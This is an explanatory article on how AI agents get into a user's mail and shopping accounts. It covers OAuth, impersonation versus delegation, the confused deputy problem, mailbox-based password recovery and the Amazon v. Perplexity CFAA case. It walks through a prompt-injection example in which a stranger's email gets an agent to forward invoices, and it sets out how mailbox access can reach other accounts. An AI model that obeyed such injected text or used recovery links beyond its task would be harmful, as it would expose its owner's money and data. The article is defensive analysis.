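# AI agents in personal accounts: separating the agent's authority from the owner's

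## What it means to share an account with an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes actions such as sending mail or filling in forms to pursue a goal that a person has set. Many of those goals require access to the person's existing accounts. How the agent gets access determines what else it can do there and whether anyone else can tell that an agent is acting.

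Suppose Maya wants an agent to file the newsletters in her mailbox, reply to people who write asking to meet her, and book a hotel room on a travel site that has her credit card saved. Maya is the owner, meaning that the accounts belong to her and the agent acts for her. The three jobs need quite different powers, though they probably all look like chores to her. Filing requires the agent to read and move her mail, replying requires it to write to people in her name, and booking requires it to spend her money.

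For each request to one of these accounts, the service has to establish who is making it (authentication) and decide what that party may do (authorization). Maya authenticates herself by typing her password, and perhaps a code from her phone. Authorization is then simple, because she may do nearly everything in her own account: read, send and delete mail, change the password, or close the account. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a party's authority as everything it can reach and bring about, and a permission as a single allowed operation. It calls any person or program that holds such rights a principal. Maya is a principal at her mail service, and whether her agent is one too depends on how she gives it access.

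### Three ways in

The quickest way for Maya to give an agent access to her account is to share her own credentials, meaning anything that proves the right to enter an account. She could type her password into the agent, or let it control a browser in which she has already logged in. The second method works without the password because the site leaves a small piece of data called a session cookie in the browser after a login, and the browser sends it with every later request. The site treats all those requests as Maya's until the session ends. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, complains in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that agents use login pages designed for humans, often without the website detecting them.

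Engineers objected to sharing passwords with software long before AI agents existed. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the objections, using the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from another site. The service has to store her password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and she can't limit how long that access lasts or which parts of the account it covers. She can shut out one such service only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposes the password and everything it protects. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft meant to replace the 2012 standard, repeats nearly the same list. The objections apply with more force to Maya's agent because it chooses its own steps instead of following ones its programmers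 wrote in advance, as a printing service does.

The second way to give an agent access to an account is OAuth, the standard that both documents describe. It lets a user authorize an application to use the account without giving it the password.

The third option is to give the agent its own identity. Google offers software developers something similar with service accounts, which belong to an application instead of a person and have their own email addresses and cryptographic keys. Maya could do something simpler by opening a second mailbox for the agent and forwarding her newsletters to it. Bhargava also favours giving agents their own identities and narrow permissions. His company is in the identity business, so he has an interest in promoting this approach, but the objections of 2012 also support it.

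### An OAuth grant, step by step

Say Maya keeps her mail at Gmail and chooses OAuth for the newsletter job. In the language of the standard she is the "resource owner" and the agent's software is the "client". Google plays the two remaining roles: an "authorization server" handles login and consent, and a "resource server" holds the mail. The grant then runs like this:

1. **Registration.** Before Maya comes into it, the company that makes the agent registers with Google and receives a client ID and, for software that runs on a server, a secret. With these it can later prove which application it is.
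2. **Request.** Maya clicks "connect my mailbox". The agent's software sends her browser to Google with a link that contains the client ID, the address to which the browser should return, and the scopes the agent wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail.
3. **Consent.** Maya logs in at Google, so the agent's software never handles her password or her phone code. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, she then gets a screen with the application's name, logo, privacy policy, terms of service and requested scopes. If the application wants several scopes, each has its own checkbox, and Maya can allow reading while refusing sending.
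4. **Code.** If she agrees, Google sends her browser back to the agent's address with an authorization code. The code opens nothing by itself. It works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
5. **Token.** The agent's server sends the code to Google together with its own ID and secret, and Google answers with an access token, the credential that the agent will actually use. This exchange bypasses Maya's browser, where other software might pick the token up.
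6. **Call.** The agent asks Gmail for a list of messages and attaches the token. Gmail checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, then returns the list. If the agent tried to send a message with a token good only for reading, Gmail should refuse.

Anyone who steals an ordinary access token can use it just as the agent can, so access tokens are short-lived (the sample in Hardt's text lasts an hour). To let the agent keep handling newsletters after that, Google can also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent's server trades for new access tokens. According to Google's *Implement server-side authorization*, this allows an application to work while the user is offline, and the consent screen does not reappear unless the application's ID or requested scopes change. Maya may therefore see that screen only once. She can still revoke the grant from her Google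 account settings without changing her password.

This is a large improvement on a shared password and answers most of the objections from 2012, but it leaves one gap that matters for agents. The scope that Maya approves specifies an operation, like reading mail, but not a purpose, like handling newsletters. Gmail would block other operations, but it would rely on the agent to read mail only for that purpose.

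### Acting as Maya and acting for Maya

In the literature on access, impersonation is a technical term that includes cases where the owner has agreed to everything, though in everyday speech the word suggests fraud. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines it using two principals, A and B. When A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within a defined context, and nobody receiving A's requests there can tell A from B. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the system treats A as B's representative.

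An agent that uses Maya's logged-in browser impersonates her. If it books the wrong hotel, the travel site's records will show that Maya booked it. If the site instead gave the agent its own login, with permission to book on her behalf, that would be delegation, and the records would show both Maya and the agent.

It is easy to run this together with the question of how much the agent may do. Jones and colleagues point out that a credential for impersonation can be narrow: limited in scope, limited in time, even good for a single use. So Maya could cut the agent's rights down to almost nothing and it might still be acting as her. An ordinary OAuth grant sits somewhere in between. Google knows which application it issued the token to, but when the agent uses that token to answer a request to meet, the other person gets a message from Maya's address with nothing in it to show that she didn't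 write it. (Some tokens do name both parties.)

Limiting an agent's rights follows the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. The newsletter job doesn't need permission to send mail. The hotel job needs permission to make one purchase, but not access to Maya's past trips or account settings. The rule is simple, though matching these needs to the permissions Gmail offers takes more work. Google tells developers to follow the rule by requesting each permission only when the app needs it. For example, an app with an "Add to Calendar" button should wait until the user presses the button before requesting access to the calendar.

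Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority, and that different routes to the same goal can require different permissions. If somebody writes to Maya, "Can we meet on Thursday?" and she asks her agent to answer, the agent could check her calendar, search her old mail for what she has said about Thursday, or just write back and offer Friday. The permissions the task needs depend on which of these the agent chooses, and it chooses after Maya has already decided what access to give it.

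### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A program has ambient authority when its power comes from running as a particular user. When the program requests an operation on something, the system checks which user it is running as. The program never has to show which permission it is using, or on whose behalf. Most desktop software works this way, and so does an agent in Maya's browser. To book the room, the agent only has to press "Book". The browser automatically attaches the session cookie, and the site charges the saved card. The browser would also attach that cookie to a request to cancel her other trips.

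Besides the apparent problem of excess power, there is a second difficulty, and the classic account of it is the 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. It tells what Hardy, its author, calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, in a file in its own directory. So that it could write this file, Hardy's team gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for his debugging output. He had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's licence and opened it,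 and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

It was hard to say what had gone wrong. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the team later added the licence. If the compiler had refused to write to files in its own directory, it might have blocked a customer with a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files unprotected, and somebody would have had to update the list for every new one. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given action. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, and soon found that some programs needed more than two.

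Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer gives the compiler a capability for his output file, and because he has none for the billing records, he can't direct the output there. Hardy was not a neutral judge of this remedy, since his employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on the same principle, and one partly disguised anecdote can't show how common the fault was. But his diagnosis holds however common it was, because any program that acts with one party's rights on names supplied by another can be tricked in the same way.

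Maya's agent is such a program. It works with her rights, and strangers supply much of what it reads. This is unavoidable for the second job, because a message asking to meet on Thursday is supposed to affect what the agent does. Suppose the message also asks the agent to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the agent complies, it has fallen for a prompt injection, which is text in the material it reads that it wrongly follows as an instruction. It forwards the invoices with Maya's authority, since the sender has none.

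The agent is arguably in a worse position than the compiler. The compiler received a file name as a file name, at one known point in its code. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent decides its steps as it runs, from language that mixes instructions with outside observations. A token with narrow permissions would help, because an agent that cannot send mail cannot forward invoices, but an agent whose job is to answer people has to be able to send mail.

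### Why a mailbox opens other accounts

Reading Maya's mail is a greater power than it may seem, because other services use her mailbox to verify her identity. When someone clicks "forgot password" on the travel site, the site typically sends a link to the address on file, and whoever opens the link can set a new password. Some services send login codes the same way. Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key*, describe the result as a single point of failure, because once someone else controls the mailbox, the accounts registered to it are exposed as well.

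Stronger logins elsewhere help less than one would hope. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) examined what happens when users of multi-factor authentication lose the item they must present besides a password. The researchers classified the recovery procedures of 1,303 websites, then opened 71 accounts, set up the extra protection and tried to get back in as though they had lost the second item. In most cases access to the account's email address was enough, and websites often skipped checks that their own documentation described. The sample of accounts is modest, and some of those sites may have tightened their procedures since. Still, *Lost and Found* (2025), a set of slides from the Black Hat security conference, describes the same problem. Logins have moved on to fingerprints and passkeys, while recovery still relies on text messages and email.

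This means Maya's three jobs are less separate than they look. An agent that she lets read and label her email only to file newsletters could request a password reset at the travel site, read the link when it arrives, and reach the saved card, all without sending a message from her account. A site that also requires a code from her phone would stop the agent, but Maya has probably never checked which of her sites do. The attempt need not originate with the agent, since a stranger's message might prompt it.

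Maya might realise that a notice from the travel site is fake because she remembers that she has no trip booked. An agent reading the same notice may not know that, or may not think to check, but it might notice a misspelt web address that she would miss. A shared account is a problem because it gives the same rights to two parties who differ in judgement and in how easily they are deceived. The travel site cannot be stricter with one than with the other as long as both sign in as Maya.

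## Why email and web accounts assume one human user

A mail service or shopping site generally recognises an account, not the person or program using it. This simplification was reasonable for a long time because most accounts had one human user. The designers of email did think about secretaries, though, and the larger mail services have since added features for sharing a mailbox. These features are the closest Maya already has to letting an agent into her account under its own name.

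### Logging in to a mailbox

Mail programs read mail through one protocol and send it through another. Many read it through the *Internet Message Access Protocol (IMAP)*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An IMAP connection usually starts as "not authenticated", and the mail program must supply credentials before the server will accept most commands. The program then selects a mailbox, which in IMAP means a single folder such as the inbox, and can search, download, mark and delete the messages in it.

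Selecting a folder only determines where the next commands apply. The program can then select any other folder that belongs to the same user. An agent that logs in with Maya's password to file newsletters can therefore open her sent mail or a folder of tax documents, and the server has no basis for blocking it. Google also lets mail programs log in to IMAP with an OAuth token, which keeps her password from the agent. But the token must carry Google's broadest mail permission, so the agent can still open the whole mailbox.

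The agent sends mail through SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, usually with the same credentials. After logging in, it gives the server a sender address, a list of recipients and the message. The server may check that this login is allowed to use that sender address, but the IETF's *Message Submission for Mail* lists this check among its "optional actions". Providers also cap daily messages to control spam. Maya cannot use SMTP to restrict the agent to emailing people who have written to her first.

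IMAP allows some sharing between users. It separates a user's own folders, which typically only that user can open, from other users' folders, which require an explicit grant. The IETF's example is a manager who gives administrative staff access to a mailbox. *IMAP4 Access Control List (ACL) Extension* (Melnikov, 2005) revised an extension that attaches a list of rights to each folder. An IETF draft of that revision has separate rights for seeing that a folder exists, reading it, changing the flags on its messages and inserting new ones. Some mail servers support these rights, including Cyrus IMAP (*Access Control Lists Rights Reference*), but Gmail's server doesn't normally list the extension among its features.

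But these rights are assigned to a named user. If the agent logs in as Maya, the server gives it Maya's rights, no matter how carefully she has set up the lists. The lists would help only if the agent had its own login.

Programs have acted for users through IMAP before. Another IETF document describes a voicemail gateway that stores voicemail in the user's mailbox and marks each message as read once the user has listened to it by phone. The gateway logs in with an administrator's credentials and acts on behalf of one user after another, so engineers had already found a way to separate the credential from the mailbox it opened. But they designed this for trusted equipment with access to many people's mail, and an agent that works for one person needs much narrower access.

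### Who wrote a message and who sent it

An email's header, the block of fields above the text, can name two parties. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) defines "From" as whoever is responsible for writing the message and "Sender" as whoever is responsible for transmitting it. If a secretary sends a message for another person, the secretary's address goes in "Sender" and the author's in "From". If the same party wrote and sent the message, there should be no "Sender" field.

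This seems to be what Maya needs. Her address would go in "From" and the agent's in "Sender", and recipients could see both. An older standard even provided for programs. The *Standard for the Format of ARPA Internet Text Messages* (1982) defines "Sender" as the authenticated identity of the "person, system or process" that sends the message. A shared login name is not adequate, because the field has to identify a single responsible party. Because programs "cannot be held accountable for their behavior", the standard strongly recommends that mail from a program also name the human responsible for it. In his notes on mail headers, Bernstein quotes this definition beside a later one that omits the word "authenticated".

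An AI agent doesn't fit the secretary's role exactly, because the standard's secretary transmits what someone else has written, while Maya's agent would often write the reply too. Resnick's definition of an author includes systems, so on a literal reading the agent is the author and Maya's address doesn't belong in "From". One could also argue that Maya is responsible for the writing because she set the agent to work. The format has no field for a person when someone else wrote and sent the message on their behalf.

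The larger obstacle is that recipients may never see the "Sender" field. Many mail services use DMARC, a system for checking that the domain in the "From" address (the part after the @) authorised the message. DMARC's designers decided against checking "Sender" too because, as the IETF explains in the May 2026 standard, mail programs handle the field inconsistently and users might not see it. If DMARC relied on "Sender", a forger could put an address that passes the check there and a bank's address in "From", where the victim would look.

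This protection against impersonation by strangers is sensible, but it also makes writing as Maya easier for her agent than writing openly on her behalf. Suppose the company behind the agent sends her replies from its own servers, with her Gmail address in "From" and its own address accurately given in "Sender". The message fails the DMARC check because Gmail's domain never authorised those servers, and the recipient's mail service may treat it as a forgery. To pass, the agent has to send the reply through Maya's Gmail account.

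Mailing lists ran into the same difficulty. Crocker (2021), in *Email Author Header Field*, describes how they began replacing the author's address in "From" with their own, so a recipient sees something like "Example User via Example List". He proposes a separate "Author" field that intermediaries would leave alone, though only as an experiment. He also finds no evidence that misleading author information in a header changes what people do. If he is right, DMARC's emphasis on the visible address may protect users less than its designers hoped, and people might also overlook an accurate label naming an agent.

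### Session cookies and bot detection

Session cookies build the assumption of a single user into web accounts. A cookie shows that someone logged in from Maya's browser, but not which person or program clicked a button.

Websites have had trouble with this before. In cross-site request forgery, Maya visits a malicious page while logged in to the travel site, and the page makes her browser send the travel site a request to cancel her booking. The browser attaches her cookie, and the cancellation goes through. Sites now put a secret value in their own forms and reject requests that lack it, and browsers withhold some cookies from requests that other sites start. Both defences check which site a request came from, so an agent that clicks "Cancel" on the travel site's own page gets past them by sending the same request Maya would have sent. Many sites ask for the password again before a sensitive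 change, such as a new email address, which stops an agent that has only the cookie, unless the browser's password manager fills in the password.

Sites also try to tell people from programs, mostly to keep the programs out. Criminals use scripts to try millions of stolen passwords, and resellers use scripts to buy up concert tickets. The best-known defence is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for a person and hard for a computer. Bot-detection software may also check, without the visitor noticing, how the mouse moves, how fast forms are filled in, whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre, and whether the browser reports that a program is controlling it.

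Such checks sort visitors into humans and machines, but Maya's agent is a machine acting for a human customer. If the site detects the agent as a machine, it blocks it along with the thieves' scripts. If detection fails, perhaps because the agent solves the puzzle, as current models often can, the site treats the agent as Maya. Some agents avoid the problem by handing the browser back to their user whenever a login page or CAPTCHA appears. Maya then proves that she is human, and the agent continues in the same session. To admit customers' agents and exclude other bots, a site would need some way to recognise those agents, which is the purpose of recent proposals for signed agent requests.

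### Account terms and activity logs

An account's legal terms usually assume one user too. They tell the customer to keep her password secret and make her responsible for whatever is done with it. This gives the company someone to hold accountable when things go wrong, but it doesn't provide for a second party with fewer rights. Some terms also restrict automated access, and one of Amazon's objections to the shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity is that the agent didn't identify itself.

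Activity logs don't identify the agent either. Gmail shows users the type of each recent access (a browser or a phone, for instance), its location and its time. The agent's entries look just like Maya's if it works in her own browser, and like a break-in if it runs in a data centre. Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email* warns organisations that Gmail might temporarily lock an account when several people sign in to it from different places.

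In a blog post about AI agents that operate browsers, Haldar complains that nobody can audit what an agent does with the owner's password. He also claims that no standard exists for an application acting as a user's delegate, but this overlooks the token exchange that Jones and colleagues defined. His complaint still holds for services that haven't adopted something like that exchange.

### Gmail delegation

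Gmail has one feature that departs from this pattern. The owner of a personal account can name up to ten delegates, who open the mailbox from their own Gmail accounts without needing the owner's password. Under Google's instructions, Maya would prove her identity and then enter the delegate's address in her settings. The delegate would receive an invitation that expires after a week, and access may take up to 24 hours after the delegate accepts.

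Giving an agent delegate access would already solve several problems. The agent would log in under its own name. It couldn't change Maya's password, chat as her or open her Google Account settings. Google also blocks delegates from using features that link mail to its other services, such as saving attachments to Drive. Maya could remove the agent in her settings without affecting other delegates. Messages the agent sent from her account would show its own address.

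The University of Michigan's *Google: Add or Remove Email Delegation* shows that the recipient of such a message sees the owner's address, followed by the word "via" and the delegate's address. This is about as close as everyday email comes to Resnick's secretary. However, the label is optional. Michigan's instructions explain how to show only the owner's address, which hides the assistant from recipients, and Google's guide for administrators of work accounts, *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account*, offers the same choice.

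The delegate can read, send and delete mail. These help pages don't mention any way to restrict a delegate to newsletters or certain recipients, or any separate cap on how many messages a delegate may send. According to Google, delegation doesn't raise an account's ordinary limits, so an agent stuck in a loop could presumably use up Maya's sending allowance for the day.

The rule against changing the password also doesn't protect Maya's other accounts, because a delegate can still open the reset links they send to the mailbox. The delegate could then delete both the link and the notice that the password had changed.

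The feature is also hard for an agent to use because Google built it for people. Michigan lists only Gmail's website and mobile app as ways for a delegate to get in. An agent would probably have to get past a login page designed to keep bots out, then click through the pages like a human user. In a work account, the delegate must also belong to the same organisation, so an employee couldn't add an outside company's agent unless the employer gave that agent an account.

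### Outlook's folder permissions

Microsoft's Outlook divides a mailbox more finely, at least for work accounts on Exchange and Microsoft 365. The owner chooses a permission level for each folder. A "Reviewer" can read its items. An "Author" can also create items and change or delete the ones they created, while an "Editor" can change or delete any item. A delegate might therefore run Maya's calendar without access to her inbox.

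Outlook also has two permissions for sending mail from someone else's account. If a delegate has "send on behalf" permission, the recipient sees both the delegate's name and the owner's. If an administrator has granted the delegate "send as" permission, the recipient sees only the owner's name. This difference is close to the one between delegation and impersonation, and office workers have used both permissions for years.

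If Maya had an account of this kind, she could set up a mail rule that moves likely newsletters into one folder, and make the agent an Editor of that folder alone. The agent wouldn't see a password-reset link unless the rule misfiled one. This would be an improvement over Gmail delegation, but the rule would do much of the sorting she wanted the agent to do.

Requests to meet are harder. Outlook can send a delegate copies of the calendar invitations that reach the owner, and the delegate can then accept or decline them without opening the inbox. This works because the software can recognise an invitation as a distinct type of item. But many people write "Can we meet on Thursday?" in an ordinary email, and the agent has to read the inbox to find those messages. Folder permissions can't select messages by their meaning. They also don't control whom the agent may write to on Maya's behalf, or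 how often.

### Treating the agent as an assistant

Perhaps these gaps matter less than they seem to. Google's example of a delegate is an administrative assistant, and human assistants have had this kind of access for decades. Hardly any employer gives an assistant a list of permitted recipients. A manager picks someone trustworthy, explains the job and withdraws access if things go badly. Maya could treat her agent the same way, without waiting for anyone to agree on a new standard. She could open an account for it, make it a delegate, leave the "via" label on and tell it what she wants.

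This is clearly better than sharing a password, and the label addresses much of the worry about agents that nobody can detect. But under tight permissions, an assistant that must keep asking for access is not much help. If agents become as dependable as a good secretary, finer controls might not be worth the trouble.

But broad access works for human assistants largely because of things outside the mail system. An assistant has a job and a reputation to lose. A program has neither, as the 1982 standard correctly stated, and although its maker has both, the maker isn't reading Maya's mail. An assistant who received a stranger's request for last month's invoices would probably find it odd and ask about it. An agent might do so too, and some agents may well be harder to fool than some assistants. But a person who misunderstands an instruction might send three bad replies in a morning, while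 an agent could send hundreds in a few minutes. Many people may also use the same agent, so an attacker who finds wording that fools it can send that wording to all of them, whereas a con artist who fools one secretary has to start again with the next.

The comparison with an assistant therefore supports giving the agent its own name and a way to dismiss it more than it supports giving it full access to the mailbox. Maya might reasonably accept the risk of full access for newsletters if little in her mail could hurt her. For the hotel, she doesn't have the option of giving the agent separate access, because Gmail delegation covers only mail and few consumer travel sites let a customer add an assistant with a separate login. Corporate booking systems often let one employee arrange another's trips, so the obstacle isn't technical. On an ordinary travel site, Maya can either lend the agent her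 session or book the room herself.

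## Whether a website may refuse an agent its user has let in

If Maya lends the agent her session on the travel site, she has agreed to what it does there, but the site hasn't. The site could block the agent, hold Maya to the terms she accepted when she opened her account, or sue the company that makes the agent. Her consent may be a good defense to a lawsuit without preventing the site from blocking the agent. An August 2026 ruling in Amazon's suit against Perplexity over its shopping agent was the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The ruling dealt only with computer-hacking law.

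### How Perplexity's agent shops on Amazon

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Smith (2026), the judge who wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes how it works. Suppose a customer asks for a pack of batteries. The browser, running on her computer, loads a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction on where to go next. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, and the process repeats until the Assistant has placed the order. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity, stressed in its brief that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon receives requests only from the customer's browser, in the customer's session.

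Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet came out that it would not permit this, and did so again afterwards. Much of the quarrel concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each website to identify its software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would show when the Assistant was active. It had an obvious reason not to, since Amazon would have used the string to block the Assistant. Amazon at first detected and blocked the Assistant anyway, and the two companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string to get around the block.

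### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s, and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but private parties can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, which in practice includes almost any computer on the internet. It also had to show that Perplexity lacked authorization or exceeded it, that Perplexity obtained information this way, and that the losses were at least $5,000 within a year.

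The customers had clearly given the Assistant permission, so Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* to argue that their permission wasn't enough. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that case in 2016. Power ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotional campaign, it got its users' consent to send messages to their friends inside Facebook. Facebook wrote to Power telling it to stop, but Power carried on. The court held that Power might reasonably have relied on its users' consent before the letter, but not after it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even if users voluntarily shared their credentials.

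The judges in that case explained their reasoning with an analogy. A man borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box, with the friend's agreement, and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank throws him out and tells him not to return. Having the key doesn't entitle him to come back, because he needs the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to enter the building. This is a good argument for requiring both permissions, but much of its persuasiveness comes from the shotgun. It would seem much less reasonable for a bank to turn away a polite man with a key because it preferred customers to come in person and see its advertisements for loans.

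The 2016 decision also gave ordinary users some protection, because the court said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Power's case was different because it had received a direct order to stay out.

Judge Maxine Chesney, who heard Amazon's case in California, thought Perplexity was in much the same position. On 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, and sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. Toward the $5,000 in losses, she counted the hours Amazon's employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, her order barred Perplexity from using agents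 in Amazon's protected systems and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. Chesney had indicated earlier that it was a close call, and she delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 17 March that the appeals court had suspended the ban.

### Who "accesses" the website

The appeal came to depend on the meaning of the word "access". In 2021, the Supreme Court had said in *Van Buren v. United States* that accessing a computer means entering the system itself or a part of it, such as a file, folder or database. That definition is clear enough when a person breaks in from a keyboard, but less clear when a customer gives an instruction, a company's servers work out the steps, and a program on the customer's computer carries them out.

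Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon's computers. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't decide what to do next, while the Assistant acts on its own and gets its directions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison at the hearing in June 2026, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

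On 4 August the court, with Tung on the panel, ruled for Perplexity. Smith wrote that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon. The court also rejected the possibility that Perplexity accessed Amazon by using the Assistant as its tool. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but those activities "by themselves" do not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The user enters them, with the Assistant's help. Because only the customer had accessed the site, the court did not have to decide whether her permission would have been enough for Perplexity.

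Smith pointed out that the 2016 court in *Power Ventures* focused on authorization and simply assumed that Power had accessed Facebook. He also declined to rely fully on a 2022 case that Perplexity cited, in which a browser extension recorded what Facebook sent to its users, because that extension only collected data passively and the Assistant does more.

A reader can easily agree with the result and still find the middle of the argument thin. Companies access computers through software all the time, so it matters little that the Assistant isn't a person. The question is whose tool it was at that moment. The customer gave one instruction ("buy batteries"), and Perplexity's servers gave all the smaller ones that led to the order. Smith doesn't explain at much length why the customer's instruction should count and Perplexity's should not. The Californian law makes this harder to explain, because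 it covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed and defines access to include causing input to it. The court said that the two claims had to succeed or fail together because liability under both laws depends on which person was responsible.

Smith's better argument is that if the Assistant's visits were unauthorized access, as Amazon claims, a customer who sent it shopping might have helped to commit a federal crime. The court doubted that Congress intended this. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. These are good reasons not to read a hacking law broadly, but they don't show that Amazon must allow agents.

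The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon feared that the Assistant might make shopping worse by not picking the best price or delivery method. Smith thought this too abstract, and found it equally unclear how much customers would blame the Assistant for a worse experience, since they had chosen to use it. Amazon's security expert had listed several risks, but only one involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon.

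### What happened next

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, as FindLaw reported. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the August ruling in place on 10 September. That ended the dispute over the temporary ban, at least in the Ninth Circuit, but the lawsuit went back to Chesney's court.

Amazon then changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The accusation matters because the ruling depended heavily on how Comet works. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Perplexity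 Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. An employee who sends the Assistant to Amazon is presumably acting for Perplexity, so the company could hardly reply that a customer had accessed the site.

On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had narrowed the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The ruling only allows Amazon to try to prove those claims.

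### What the court left open

The August opinion is very narrow. The judges estimated Amazon's chances on the facts then before them without giving a final verdict, and they said explicitly that they were not establishing a legal regime for AI agents.

One open question is whether it matters where the agent runs. Comet's requests leave from the customer's computer. Many other agents work in a browser on their maker's servers, so the company's machines contact the website. The court expressly did not decide whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant in a way that means Perplexity enters Amazon's servers. The law firm Cooley, in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, concludes that agents that don't relay their traffic through the user's computer carry a greater risk, and that greater autonomy might also change the outcome. If Maya's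 agent ran in a data centre, its maker could not count on the August ruling, even if the agent booked the same room in the same way.

Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects this to give developers a strong incentive to build agents that operate through users' own browsers and devices. If she is right, that would be bad for shared accounts, because the law would encourage the design that does least to separate the agent's authority from the owner's. An agent in Maya's browser can do everything her session allows, and it is the kind of agent the travel site will have the most trouble telling apart from her.

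The contract question is also open. Smith wrote in a footnote that the outcome doesn't affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Nor did the court decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, which covers wrongs such as negligence or interfering with someone's property. Older cases suggest that Amazon might succeed with such claims. In comments accompanying *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points to the 2007 case *Ticketmaster v. RMG*. On Goldman's reading, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software to buy up scarce tickets and helped them avoid being blocked. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, even though it was the brokers who used the software.

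Goldman also asks how the ruling affects users. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon, she may also be the one breaking its rules. Maya seems unlikely to face a criminal case, given what the court said about innocent users. A dispute with the travel site over her own account seems more likely.

Nothing in the ruling prevents a website from blocking an agent. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September, after Meta declined its request to take Amazon's store out of Muse. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse shopping began to see a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon blocked Muse even though these customers had validly consented to its acting for them.

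### Should the owner's permission be enough?

The law professor Orin Kerr proposed an answer for shared passwords in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016). He would ask whether the person using the password is the account holder's agent, in the legal sense of someone acting on another's behalf. The account holder's authorization covers such an agent, but not someone using the password for their own purposes. Kerr was writing about people and companies, but the test carries over quite well to AI agents. A company whose software books the room Maya asked for is acting on her behalf. If it also kept screenshots of her past trips to build an advertising profile, it would be acting for itself, and her permission to book a room wouldn't cover that.

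Kerr's test addresses when entering an account counts as trespass. It protects the agent's maker from a hacking claim, but it doesn't oblige the travel site to let the agent in. People who speak of a right to delegate often want sites to have that obligation too, which needs a separate argument.

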